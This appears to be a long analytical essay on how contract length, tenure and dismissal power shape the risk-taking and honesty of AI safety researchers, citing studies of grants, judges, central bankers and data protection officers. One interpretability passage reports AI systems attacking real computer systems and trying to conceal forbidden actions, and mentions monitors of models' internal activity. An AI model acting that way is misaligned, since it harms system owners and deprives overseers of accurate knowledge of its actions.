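|---|---|
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from the last ten rounds | 80% |
| The same, but low profits in the first ten rounds end the game | 45% |
| The same, with $2.50 for anyone whose game ends early | 65% |

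Paying participants only for later profits, rather than for profits throughout, doubled the share who found the best location. The threat of an early end removed most of that gain. Adding a severance payment of about a tenth of participants' $24 average earnings restored more than half of what the threat had removed. An employer that can't offer long contracts might therefore encourage more ambitious work by promising a few months' pay to anyone whose contract it doesn't renew.

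The fixed wage was less effective than paying for later success, even though early failure did not reduce pay under either scheme. Only 55 percent of participants on a fixed wage kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82 percent of those whose pay depended on the last ten rounds. Security made people willing to try other locations, but they searched more systematically when they could also earn more from what they found.

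Ederer and Manso set the profit target for continuing low enough for participants to reach by following the old manager's advice. If the known strategy had been too weak to reach the target, the threat of termination might have pushed people to experiment. A safety team that will close unless it makes a major discovery is in that position, because cautious work won't keep it open. The experiment also lasted about an hour and included a better location that participants could find, whereas a safety researcher may spend two years on a question that turns out to have no useful answer.

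### How funders treat risky research

Funders seem to renew risky work less often. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 grant cycles at the NIH, the American medical research funder, between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways, including how far scientists had moved from their earlier work and how often their papers were either great successes or failures. The riskiest tenth of grants were renewed less often than the safest tenth, by 4 to 11 percentage points depending on the measure. The penalty was larger for inexperienced investigators.

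The measures of risk depend on how the research turned out, so some of these grants may have lost their funding because the work had gone badly, which is a good reason not to renew them. But among the grants that the NIH renewed, the riskier ones led to papers that patents cited more often. Azoulay and Greenblatt take this as a sign that reviewers may be too cautious. A scientist who expects to be penalized for risky work has a reason to propose something safer.

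### The Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known evidence that longer-term funding leads to bolder research comes from American biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research organisation, with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed its investigators for five years at a time and often renewed them. It encouraged them to take risks and continued to support them for two years if it decided against renewal. NIH grants lasted three to five years, had more specific aims and ended immediately if not renewed, according to MIT News. The institute's first review was also fairly lenient. Investigators believed that reviewers cared more about whether they had started uncertain new projects than about what they had achieved so far,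 according to Nintil, a blog that examined a study of the two funders in detail.

The study tracked the work, until 2006, of 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had appointed between 1993 and 1995. It compared them with one group of 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers and another of 92 scientists with MERIT awards, which the NIH gives to especially promising projects.

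The Howard Hughes Medical Institute chooses people who are already successful, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of its funding. To correct for this, Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records made them look like probable appointees. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointment date, so that a constant difference in ability would cancel out.

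According to the study's preferred estimates, which Nintil quotes, a Howard Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 percent compared with the prize winners, and output of papers among the most cited 1 percent by 96 percent. MIT News, covering an earlier version of the study, reported that the Howard Hughes scientists had about as many papers in the top 5 percent as the MERIT group but 50 percent more in the top 1 percent.

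The investigators also seem to have moved into newer areas. Their papers' keywords were about 10 percent more varied than those of the prize winners, and a wider range of journals cited their work. They published 35 percent more "flops", papers with fewer citations than their own least-cited paper from before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues regard this as evidence of greater risk-taking, since a funder that merely picked brilliant people should not get more failures. But total output rose by 39 percent, so flops did not clearly become a larger share of the work.

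### Selection and money

Much of the gap existed before Howard Hughes appointed the investigators. According to Nintil, they already had 2.28 times as many papers in the top 1 percent as the prize winners before their appointment, and 2.65 times as many over their whole careers. Azoulay and colleagues tried to adjust for such differences, but their estimate of 96 percent comes from a method more sensitive to trends that began before the appointment. Their simpler before-and-after comparison gives 43 percent.

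The selectors may also have noticed promise that publication records don't show. They interviewed candidates, and the characteristics in the study explain only 16 percent of the variation in who became an investigator. Nintil compares the prize winners to fund managers chosen because they had five good years. Some of the prize winners would have been lucky, and their results would fall back towards the average whatever funding they received.

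Azoulay and colleagues reply that universities nominated scientists to Howard Hughes, so scientists could not apply on their own. The two groups had also worked on equally novel topics beforehand, which makes it less likely that Howard Hughes simply attracted people who were about to try something new. But universities could still have nominated such people if they knew what the institute liked.

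The Howard Hughes Medical Institute also gives its investigators prestige, the freedom to change direction, and recently about $1 million a year each. Even if this support caused the whole improvement, the study can't show how much came from the longer horizon.

Another American programme suggests that very long support may not be necessary. The NIH Director's Pioneer Award funds scientists for up to five years to pursue a broad research plan. Nintil describes an evaluation in which outside experts rated the work of 35 winners well above that of scientists on ordinary NIH grants and only slightly below that of Howard Hughes investigators, whose median support lasts 16 years. Selection could again explain some of the difference in these ratings. In an earlier evaluation, 80 percent of the unsuccessful applicants pursued at least part of their idea anyway, with other grants or no funding.

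### What professors would do with a longer grant

To avoid the selection problem, Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, surveyed professors at 150 American universities about imaginary grants. They showed each professor a grant of random size and length and asked how it would change their work. The possible answers included taking on riskier projects, working faster and making results more reliable.

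Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not professors without tenure. Longer grants made professors in general less inclined to hurry, and did not affect how much attention they gave to reliability. Changing a grant by a realistic amount, about 15 to 30 percent, changed the chance of choosing a given strategy by only 1 to 2 percentage points.

An untenured professor with a five-year grant and a tenure decision in three years is still sure of a job for only three years, so a longer grant may make little difference. Myers and Tham also suggest another explanation, that tenured professors have built up enough reputation and resources to take risks. If the first explanation is right, extending a safety project's budget will do little for researchers whose contracts end before the project does.

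On average, the professors would give up about $50,000 of a grant to make it a year longer, but they valued a 1 percent increase in its size almost four times as much as a 1 percent increase in its length. Most professors, however, have a university salary and can expect to win other grants. A temporary appointee at the UK AI Security Institute whose salary ends with the contract would probably give up more money for an extra year.

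The survey's findings are compatible with the Howard Hughes study because a grant that lasts four years instead of three is a much smaller change than many years of generous support with a lenient first review. Hypothetical answers may also understate how much people change their behavior once they have the money. Still, given the small effects in the survey, adding six months to a contract is unlikely on its own to have much effect on what a safety researcher attempts.

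### The case for short terms

Some successful research organisations deliberately limit how long people stay. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds new technology for the US military, usually appoints its programme managers for three to five years. DARPA built the computer network that grew into the internet, and its supporters see the short terms as one reason for its success. Managers have to act quickly, new ones regularly bring fresh knowledge, and few stay long enough to defend a programme that no longer deserves funding.

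DARPA programme managers generally expect to leave on schedule, whatever their results, so choosing a safe project does little to help them keep their job, though they must still consider their reputation with the next employer. A single four-year term could therefore encourage a safety researcher to attempt something harder than four one-year contracts would, although the team would certainly lose that person at the end. This incentive weakens over time, because someone in the final year has little reason to start a slow project.

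DARPA programme managers mostly choose and fund research by people at universities and companies. Those researchers usually have their own employers and may keep their jobs when a programme ends, unlike someone at a safety nonprofit whose salary depends on the project.

There is also a case for ending unpromising research quickly. Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015), whose model Nintil discusses, concluded that a funder looking for breakthroughs should start many projects and stop those that show little promise. Nintil objects that the model assumes a fixed supply of projects. If scientists expect an early review, they may never propose projects that need a long time to show results.

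An employer can get some of the benefits of both short and long contracts by reviewing projects often while giving researchers longer contracts. A researcher whose experiment looks hopeless after six months would then move to another project, and would have less reason to hide the bad news. In Manso's model, the researcher must know how the first attempt went to decide what to do next, so exploration depends on prompt feedback as well as job security.

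### Release deadlines and long research programmes

Some safety work suits short contracts. Suppose a company plans to release a model in six weeks and wants to know whether the model could help someone carry out a cyber-attack. The evaluation team has established tests, a firm deadline and a result that its manager can check. This work resembles Manso's known method, for which short contracts work as well as long ones. Pierre Azoulay told MIT News that science needs a mix of exploration and steady work on known ideas, and that nobody knows the right proportions.

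Designing a new kind of test is much less predictable than running an existing one. An evaluator might spend a year looking for a way to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and find nothing that works. If the same people also run the pre-release tests, they will usually prioritise the next launch, because missing a deadline is more obvious than failing to discover a new test.

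Research on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, shows the same conflict over a longer period. Anthropic's team had mainly sought a full explanation of how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also continues some basic research on how models think and how they apply what they learn to new situations.

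Lindsey's main reason is that safety work needs interpretability now. Companies often check a model by reading its answers and written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. The team therefore wants monitors that examine a model's internal activity. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. It has also proved difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, while methods that translate internal activity into text are making progress.

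These reasons concern the models and the research itself, so the change is not evidence that insecure jobs had made the team cautious. It does show that even researchers with complete job security may have good reason to prefer quicker work. In Manso's model, a new method is valuable because the researcher can keep using it. If AI systems change so fast that a finding stays useful for only two years, a ten-year contract does not make it useful for longer.

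Eighteen months is still long by the standards of many safety jobs. It is more than four times the length of an Anthropic fellowship, and long enough to include at least one company performance review.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems where it could measure progress, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). One commenter objected that choosing research by its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin, for instance, could hardly have predicted how their work would change the world.

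Some researchers also remain hopeful about the longer programme. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread early evidence that networks mix unrelated ideas together. Cammarata spent many months studying individual neurons and now thinks that researchers can understand most of them, even in very large models. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how leading models work, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Because experts disagree this much, it would be risky for every team to give up the long programme at once, even if each has good reasons to do so.

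A long programme needs protected resources as well as secure jobs. In May 2026, Anthropic moved the target date for the first phase of its "Moonshot R&D" projects from mid-May to the end of September so that it could use the resources for a safety goal it considered more valuable at the time. The decision may well have been right, but researchers who expect such delays have a reason to choose projects that will finish before priorities change, even if they have permanent contracts. Manso suggests that companies pay for experiments from a central fund, so that a failed experiment does not reduce a department's own budget. A safety team could similarly reserve some of its computing time for slow projects and agree not to reclaim it before a fixed date.

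## How the power to dismiss affects what people say

Job security can also affect how honestly researchers report what they find. Safety researchers at an AI company often assess products that their employer wants to sell, so a harsh assessment can upset the people who decide whether those researchers keep their jobs. A company could keep its whole safety team, pay for slow projects and still launch a dangerous model because someone softened a report.

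### How a report becomes softer

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a new model can break into a company's network, and the model succeeds in three of twenty attempts. The evaluator could defensibly write that the model "gives attackers real help" or that it "occasionally succeeds under favourable conditions". The product team wants to launch on Thursday, and the evaluator's manager will decide in two months whether to renew the evaluator's contract.

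A manager can see the tone of a harsh safety report and the delay it causes, but usually can't see whether the warning was right. If the company delays the launch and fixes the flaw, no attack happens, but none would happen after a false alarm either. A mild report also tends to look correct, because most flaws never lead to a public disaster.

An evaluator who is dismissed could lose their salary, unvested shares and access to the models they study. This risk can affect what they write even if nobody threatens them. They may remember that a colleague who delayed the last launch got a poor review, even if the review had nothing to do with the delay. They then choose milder wording, and may sincerely believe it is more balanced.

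Softer reports also make honest good news less useful. Suppose one in five models up for launch has a serious flaw and the evaluator always finds it. If the evaluator reports every flaw, a reassuring report means the model has no serious flaw. If the evaluator plays down half of the flaws, 10 of every 90 reassuring reports describe a flawed model, and executives can't tell which ones.

A team's reports can become milder even if no evaluator softens their own. Suppose half the evaluators are strict and half are lenient, and at each renewal the employer keeps 70 percent of the strict ones and 90 percent of the lenient ones. After three renewals, strict evaluators make up about a third of those who remain.

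Which way job insecurity pushes researchers depends on who controls their funding or next job. A nonprofit researcher whose funder worries about AI catastrophe may have a reason to exaggerate, since finding that a danger is small could make the next grant harder to win. The companies whose models the UK AI Security Institute tests don't decide whether its staff's contracts are renewed, but a temporary appointee who hopes to work for one of those companies next still has a reason to please it.

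### Length, renewal and grounds for removal

People often use "job security" to mean a long contract, a good chance of renewal or protection from early dismissal. These affect honesty in different ways. A long contract postpones the next decision about the researcher's job. Ruling out renewal leaves no such decision for the researcher to influence. Limits on the grounds for removal restrict when the employer can dismiss the researcher before the contract ends.

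Suppose a job is worth £30,000 a year more to a researcher than the next-best one, and a harsh report would cut the chance of a two-year renewal from 80 to 60 percent. The report would then cost the researcher an expected £12,000 (0.2 × 2 × £30,000). The same report would cost the researcher nothing in that job under a six-year contract that the employer cannot renew and can end early only for misconduct.

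But if the employer can end the six-year contract at a month's notice, the researcher loses most of this protection. A researcher with five years left has more to lose, so even a 10 percent chance of dismissal has an expected cost of about £15,000, more than on the two-year contract.

The table shows how these features combine in real jobs. A data protection officer checks whether an organisation follows the law on personal data.

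| Post | Length | Renewal | Early removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge at the European Court of Human Rights, since 2010 | Nine years | No | Only if two-thirds of the other judges find that the judge no longer meets the conditions of office |
| Data protection officer at an EU institution | Three to five years | Yes | Only with the consent of an outside supervisor |
| Data protection officer at a German company that must have one | Often no end date | Not needed | Only for just cause |
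| Senior temporary appointee at the UK AI Security Institute | Up to two years | Only with outside approval | Depends on the contract |
| Safety researcher at a US AI company | Usually no end date | Not needed | Usually any reason the law does not forbid |

A weakness of a long, non-renewable term is that the researcher needs to find another job in its last year, and the next employer may be a company whose models they have been assessing.

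### Judges who want to keep their posts

In some American states, voters decide whether a judge stays in office. In others, the governor or legislature decides, and a few states let judges serve without needing to be reelected or reappointed. *The Influence of Retention Politics on Judges' Voting* (Shepherd, 2009) uses state supreme court decisions from 1995 to 1998 to test whether these differences affect how judges vote.

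Judges whose retention depended on Republicans tended to vote in line with Republican policy, and those who depended on Democrats voted more liberally. This could be because each party chooses judges who already agree with it, but even among judges with conservative views, those who depended on Democrats voted more liberally than those who depended on Republicans. Judges also changed how they voted when the politics of the people deciding on their retention changed. Judges with permanent tenure or in their last term did not respond to political pressure in the same way.

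*Are Appointed Judges Strategic Too?* (Shepherd, 2009) examined cases closer to a safety researcher's situation, in which the government that decided on a judge's reappointment was also a party. The data covered 470 justices and more than 28,000 cases, nearly all those decided by state supreme courts in the period studied. Judges who needed reappointment by a governor or legislature were more likely than other judges to side with the government, and this tendency grew as reappointment approached. In states where the governor appoints judges, it disappeared among those in their last term before compulsory retirement.

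The differences were consistent but, in Shepherd's words, "not large". Most judges presumably decided most cases as they would have anyway. If safety evaluators behave similarly, the power to dismiss would mainly affect close calls.

Shepherd found only weak evidence that judges facing reappointment were less likely to strike down laws. One possible reason is that courts that don't want to overturn a law can refuse to hear the challenge. An evaluator can similarly leave out a test that is likely to produce an unwelcome result, and every sentence in the final report would still be true.

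Judges may also change their wording. Timmer (2019), in *The Influence of Re-Selection on Independent Decision Making in State Supreme Courts*, recalls a training session with Penny White, who lost her seat on Tennessee's supreme court in a 1996 vote after the court reversed a death sentence. White told new judges to consider how the public would understand the language in their opinions. The advice is sensible, but it also shows how one judge's loss can make others more careful about what they write.

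Judges on the European Court of Human Rights became less likely to favour their own states after the court's member states made their terms non-renewable in 2010. The court has one judge for each member state, who also sits on cases against that state. Judges could previously seek another term, which gave them a reason to favour the state that had nominated them. The change also applied to judges already in office. Molbæk-Steensig, in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, found that judges on non-renewable terms wrote more separate opinions, and that more of these opinions criticised the judge's own state and fewer defended it.

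The reform also lengthened the normal term from six years to nine, so the change may not be entirely due to the end of renewal. And a government can still influence a judge who will need another job, because it can reward loyal judges with other posts later, as Stiansen points out in *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights*.

Evidence from the EU's Court of Justice is less favourable to non-renewable terms. Its judges vote in secret, but according to *Shaping the Bench*, governments still refuse to renew some of them because of their ideology. Even so, governments reappoint most of the judges they could, because they also want judges who have influence within the court. They can tell who has influence partly from which judges their colleagues choose for important positions. *Shaping the Bench* therefore questions whether renewable terms weaken independence.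 This suggests that colleagues' opinions could protect a good but unpopular evaluator on a safety team better than anonymous reports would, since a manager can often guess who wrote a report.

Judges publish binding decisions with their reasons, and the losing party cannot edit them. A company evaluator usually writes an internal report that a manager can revise before anyone else reads it. Pressure on an evaluator is therefore harder for outsiders to notice and could have a larger effect than the one Shepherd measured.

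### Central bank governors

A central bank governor who raises interest rates to control inflation can anger a government that wants a growing economy before an election. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) examines whether countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, using data from up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989.

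Central bank governors' legal terms were a poor guide to how long they stayed. In Argentina the legal term was four years, but governors traditionally offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and they lasted about one year on average. Across all the countries, the legal term and the decade together explained only about 7 percent of the variation in how often governors changed.

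In developing countries, inflation was higher where central bank governors changed more often. Cukierman and colleagues measured inflation as π/(1 + π), where π is the annual rate, so that a few countries with extreme inflation would not dominate the results. Their estimate implies that, other things being equal, a country would have inflation of about 21 percent if it changed its governor every two years, compared with 10 percent if it did so every five.

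Low turnover among central bank governors did not guarantee independence, because an obedient governor can also stay for a long time. Iceland changed its governor only once in 29 years, yet had the highest inflation of the industrial countries.

Inflation may also cause turnover, since a government may dismiss a governor because prices are rising. Cukierman and colleagues found signs of both effects. *Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001) found that turnover often had no significant link with inflation after controlling for other factors, and that any link depended on including countries with very high inflation. *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?* (2007) covered 137 countries and found that inflation made governors more likely to lose their posts. Once this effect was accounted for, turnover no longer helped to explain inflation.

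The reason a central bank governor leaves seems to matter more than the departure itself. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) describes earlier work by Vuletin and Zhu, who found that inflation rose when a government removed a governor early or installed an ally, but not after routine replacements at the end of a term.

Bolhuis and colleagues examined 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024, and judged from news reports that 38 percent were politically motivated. After the announcement of a politically motivated change, short-term interest rates fell, inflation rose and the economy grew faster for a time. Countries whose central banks had stronger legal independence did not have fewer of these changes. The classification involves judgement. A government that replaces its governor may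 also be changing other policies that affect the economy, although expectations of looser government budgets did not seem to explain the results.

A high departure rate from a safety team is therefore weak evidence of pressure on what people say. Researchers who leave when their fixed terms end may have had more freedom than those who stayed because they never objected to anything. The comparison with central bank governors has limits, because a governor sets interest rates, whereas most safety researchers can only recommend a delay. A company can ignore a researcher's warning without dismissing anyone, so the researcher's job may be safe because the warning has no effect.

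### Data protection officers

Data protection officers may be the closest comparison to a company's safety researchers, because many of them work for the organisation they check. Under Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an organisation may not tell its officer how to do the job, and may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer also reports directly to the highest level of management.

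*Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, shows the limits of the protection EU law gives data protection officers against dismissal. A German company dismissed its head of legal affairs less than six months after she had also become its data protection officer, because it planned to outsource both roles. German law allows a company to dismiss such an officer only for just cause, and lower courts had ruled that a reorganisation was not enough. The Court of Justice held that EU law forbids only dismissals for reasons related to the officer's tasks, but that countries may add stronger protection.

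Under the EU rule alone, the case would have depended on whether the officer's work was the real reason for her dismissal, which can be very hard to prove after a reorganisation. The German rule makes that question largely irrelevant. It also protects the officer's employment for a year after the role ends, so a company can't take away the title and dismiss the person a week later. The difference would matter at AI companies, which have often merged or closed safety teams.

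The court also limited the protection, ruling that a country may not make it impossible to remove an officer who is unqualified or fails to do the job. In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the CJEU added that an officer with a conflict of interests must also be removable. That case concerned an officer who also chaired his company's works council, which represents employees. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 9 February 2023, C-453/21, X-FAB* explains that an officer has a conflict if another role involves deciding why and how the company processes personal data. The German courts eventually held the roles of data protection officer and works council chair incompatible, according to Buse's *Works council chairperson as the data protection officer*.

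Many safety researchers would fail a similar test. Someone who helps design a model's safeguards and later judges whether they work is assessing their own decisions. An AI company that copied the rule would have to separate evaluators from the people who build safeguards, and might lose some of the knowledge that makes the evaluations good.

The evidence on whether the protection works is limited. In a survey by 25 European authorities, most officers said they could act independently, according to A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers* (2024). But the survey found others who lacked independence or did not report to senior management, according to Agence Europe's *According to EDPB, data protection officers still lack resources and knowledge*. The survey had no comparison group of unprotected officers, and someone who has grown used to softening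 their advice may still feel independent.

These officers also have a detailed law to apply and a regulator they can contact. Safety researchers often have to judge dangers that no agreed legal standard covers, so an employer can more easily describe an unwelcome warning as poor judgement.

### Professors with tenure

The evidence that tenure leads professors to speak more freely is surprisingly weak. Ceci, Williams and Mueller-Johnson (2006), in *Is Tenure Justified?*, asked 1,004 academics at leading American institutions how colleagues of different ranks would respond to dilemmas such as whether to teach an unpopular course or report wrongdoing. Respondents expected full professors to be bolder than associate professors, even tenured ones. Promotion to full professor affected these expectations more than tenure did.

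The answers describe what academics expect of one another, not how they behave. They do suggest why protection from dismissal may not be enough. A tenured associate professor still needs colleagues' support for promotion, and a safety researcher who can't be dismissed may still want computing time and a place on the next project.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

An employer can also influence what people say after they leave. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign a release within 60 days or lose their vested equity, which consisted of shares in future profits. The release barred them from criticising the company for life and from mentioning the agreement.

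Many OpenAI employees received more of their pay in equity than in salary. Someone with $2 million in vested equity would have risked all of it by publishing a critical essay. Permanent employment would not have helped, because the pressure began when the job ended. The secrecy clause also made it easy for remaining colleagues to mistake a former employee's silence for satisfaction.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 without signing a promise not to criticise the company. After a report that OpenAI could cancel the vested equity of people who refused to sign, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about the provision and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. But a threat can keep people quiet even if it is never carried out. OpenAI promised not to cancel the equity of people who refused to sign. It then released most former employees from their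 promise not to criticise it, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people who had worked at Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter on 4 June 2024. It argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about AI risks, and that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focuses on illegal conduct. The letter asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism over risks, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. It also asked them not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

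All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, whereas five of the seven former employees gave their names. This fits the idea that people speak more openly when an employer can no longer dismiss them, but the numbers are very small, and one signatory who still worked at Google DeepMind used his name.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024). It had set up a hotline for anonymous concerns. In October 2024, it published its policy on raising concerns.

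Platformer found the signatories' public warnings short on detail. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. The signatories may have had little to reveal, or their agreements may have prevented them from revealing more. Outsiders could not tell which, and this uncertainty is a drawback of such agreements.

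Hundreds of OpenAI employees later signed the petition on slowing AI development. Signing a general statement with so many colleagues is much safer than sharing details of a particular model with an outsider, as the disputed dismissals of October 2026 showed.

### When protected people are wrong

Protection from dismissal makes it safer to give an honest opinion, but an honest opinion can still be wrong. Suppose a company plans to launch 100 models, 20 of which have flaws. An unprotected evaluator plays down the flaws in half of those 20, so ten flawed models launch. A protected evaluator reports all 20 but carelessly raises false alarms about a tenth of the 80 sound models. Protection then prevents ten flawed launches but needlessly delays eight sound ones. That is worthwhile if a delay lasts two weeks and a flaw could cause a major cyber-attack, but much less so if most of the flaws are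 minor.

False alarms can also become more common if evaluators never have to defend their judgements. A company can require evaluators to give reasons, and can have a second evaluator check their work, without giving the product team any say over the evaluators' jobs.

Evaluators who are protected from dismissal may still have reasons to please the company. An evaluator with $3 million in company shares benefits from a successful launch. Evaluators may also be friends with the people who built the model, or want to join that team next year.

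Employers can also respond to job protection by choosing more agreeable people. Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, examined 317 appointments of central bank governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. They used biographies, press reports and a survey of 262 economists to judge how independent each new governor was from the government. Laws meant to protect governors from interference did not lead to more independent appointments. Where central banks also gained the power to set monetary policy, such laws were associated with more political appointments.

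Governments may have chosen loyal central bank governors because they could no longer control them in other ways, although the study can't rule out other causes. The tendency was weaker in countries under outside constraints, such as those trying to join the EU. An AI company that gave its evaluators strong protection from dismissal would have a similar reason to hire people unlikely to object, and this would be harder for outsiders to notice than a government's choice of governor.

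## How academic tenure works and what it costs

Academic tenure gives academics strong job protection after a long trial period. Most American universities follow the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure* (1940), which the American Association of University Professors agreed with an association of colleges. Hundreds of institutions have adopted its principles in their own policies, often word for word, according to *Academic Tenure and Academic Freedom* (1990). Under the statement, tenure is meant to protect freedom in teaching, research and public life, and to offer enough economic security to attract able people.

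### The parts of tenure

Under the 1940 statement, probation can last at most seven years, including full-time service at other universities. Someone who moves after more than three years elsewhere can agree in writing to up to four more years of probation. Probation this long gives slow projects time to produce results. In the renewal model, a researcher well above the bar almost never loses their job at a single review after six years. The limit also stops a university from keeping someone on probation indefinitely.

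A university that denies someone tenure must give at least a year's notice before probation ends, so the decision has to come by the end of the sixth year. At Cornell, for example, an assistant professor who arrives with a new doctorate has six years to win promotion and otherwise receives a final one-year contract, according to Ghosh and Waldman's *Standard Promotion Practices versus Up-or-Out Contracts* (2009). The rejected candidate can look for another job while being paid.

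Universities usually ask scholars elsewhere to assess a candidate's work in writing. These referees won't have to work in the same department as the candidate, and they may know the subject better than anyone there. They can still be the candidate's friends or rivals, which is one reason to ask several.

A candidate who is denied tenure has to leave, even if the department would happily keep them in a junior post. This up-or-out rule forces the department to make a decision it might prefer to postpone.

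Once a professor has completed probation, a university may dismiss them only for adequate cause. If the facts are in dispute, the professor has a right to written charges, a hearing, an adviser and a full record of the proceedings. Both a committee of colleagues and the governing board should consider the case, and a charge of incompetence requires testimony from other scholars. An administrator who dislikes a professor's findings therefore has to persuade people who can judge the work. A dismissed professor receives at least a year's salary unless the offence is exceptionally serious. Tomek Korbak, by contrast, said he received no details and nothing in writing when OpenAI dismissed him.

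Universities can also end tenured posts in a financial emergency. The 1940 statement requires them to show that the emergency is genuine, so that they can't use a small budget cut as a pretext to remove a troublesome professor. A company that closed a safety team while its revenue was growing could hardly meet that standard.

### Hiring people better than yourself

Job security may also improve hiring. *Incentives in Academics* (Carmichael, 1988) argues that universities need tenure because existing professors choose the new ones. A dean who trained as a mathematician can't tell which of two young historians is better, so the history department has to decide. But if the university later dismisses its weakest historians, the department's current members have a reason to reject anyone who might outperform them.

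Suppose hiring a brilliant researcher would bring each colleague benefits worth £5,000, through better ideas and joint grants, but would raise the weakest colleague's chance of dismissal by 10 percentage points. If dismissal would cost that colleague £100,000, the added risk costs them £10,000 on average, so they do better by voting for someone weaker. With tenure, hiring the stronger candidate wouldn't put their job at risk.

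Severance pay could have the same effect. A payment of £60,000 would reduce the colleague's loss from dismissal to £40,000 and the expected cost of the recruit to £4,000, which is less than the £5,000 benefit. Carmichael's model is also consistent with universities buying out contracts and closing whole departments when money runs short. Closing a department removes its strong and weak members alike, so it gives nobody a reason to keep strong candidates out.

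*Tenure and Faculty Self-Selection Reconsidered* (2010) accepts that this is a stronger argument for tenure than academic freedom, but argues that guaranteed contracts of about ten years would remove most of the problem. That seems right for someone in the second year of such a contract, but someone in the ninth would again have a reason to fear a brilliant recruit, and a department with staggered contracts would usually have a few such people voting on hires.

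Another explanation is that tenure compensates academics for a long and risky training. In the magazine Policy Options, Carmichael rejects this explanation because athletes take similar risks and can lose their jobs after one bad season. He attributes the difference to athletic talent being easy to judge, which lets a team's managers choose the best young players without needing honest advice from older ones.

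By the same reasoning, the case for tenure is weak at an AI company where an experienced researcher leads the safety team and does the hiring. It is stronger if the leader comes from policy or product management and relies on staff to judge candidates, because a researcher who fears for their job can block a strong candidate with one lukewarm interview report. A leader who can judge candidates well may also avoid hiring a potential replacement, in which case the leader's job security matters more than the team's.

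Competition between employers weakens the argument further. If the colleague in the example could find an equally good job within weeks, dismissal might cost them £20,000 instead of £100,000, and the recruit's expected cost would be £2,000. Fast growth also weakens it, since a team that is doubling in size has little reason to dismiss anyone to make room. Carmichael's argument therefore applies best to a small, stable group with specialised knowledge and few outside offers, such as a nonprofit working on the theory of AI alignment.

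### Why candidates have to leave

The up-or-out rule can make a university lose a useful researcher whom it would otherwise keep at junior pay. Kahn and Huberman (1988), in *Two-sided Uncertainty and "Up-or-Out" Contracts*, explain the rule as a way to stop employers from understating what their staff are worth.

Suppose a company promises to raise a researcher's pay from £90,000 to £130,000 if they master its internal systems. Once they do, the researcher is worth £150,000 a year to the company but still only £90,000 to anyone else. The company gains £20,000 a year if it keeps its promise, but £60,000 if it falsely claims that the researcher fell short and keeps paying £90,000. Researchers who expect this won't bother to learn the systems.

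Under an up-or-out rule, a company that made the false claim would have to let the researcher go and lose the £20,000, so it has a reason to tell the truth. But a researcher who learned only part of the systems and is worth £110,000 also has to leave, even though both sides would prefer to continue at junior pay.

In this example, other employers don't bid for the worker, because the new skills are useless to them. Ghosh and Waldman consider a market in which other employers do bid but can't see how good someone's work is, so they make better offers to people who have been promoted. The current employer then has to pay more to keep anyone it promotes, so it promotes too few people. An up-or-out rule prevents it from keeping good people in junior jobs, but when people leave, the employer loses what they had learned about its work.

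Kahn and Huberman's reasoning suggests that employers should use up-or-out rules where staff need skills specific to one employer, while Ghosh and Waldman expect such rules where skills transfer easily and senior jobs resemble junior ones. Universities fit the second description better. For example, when Waldman spent two years visiting the University of Chicago's business school, he had to make only small changes to his Cornell courses.

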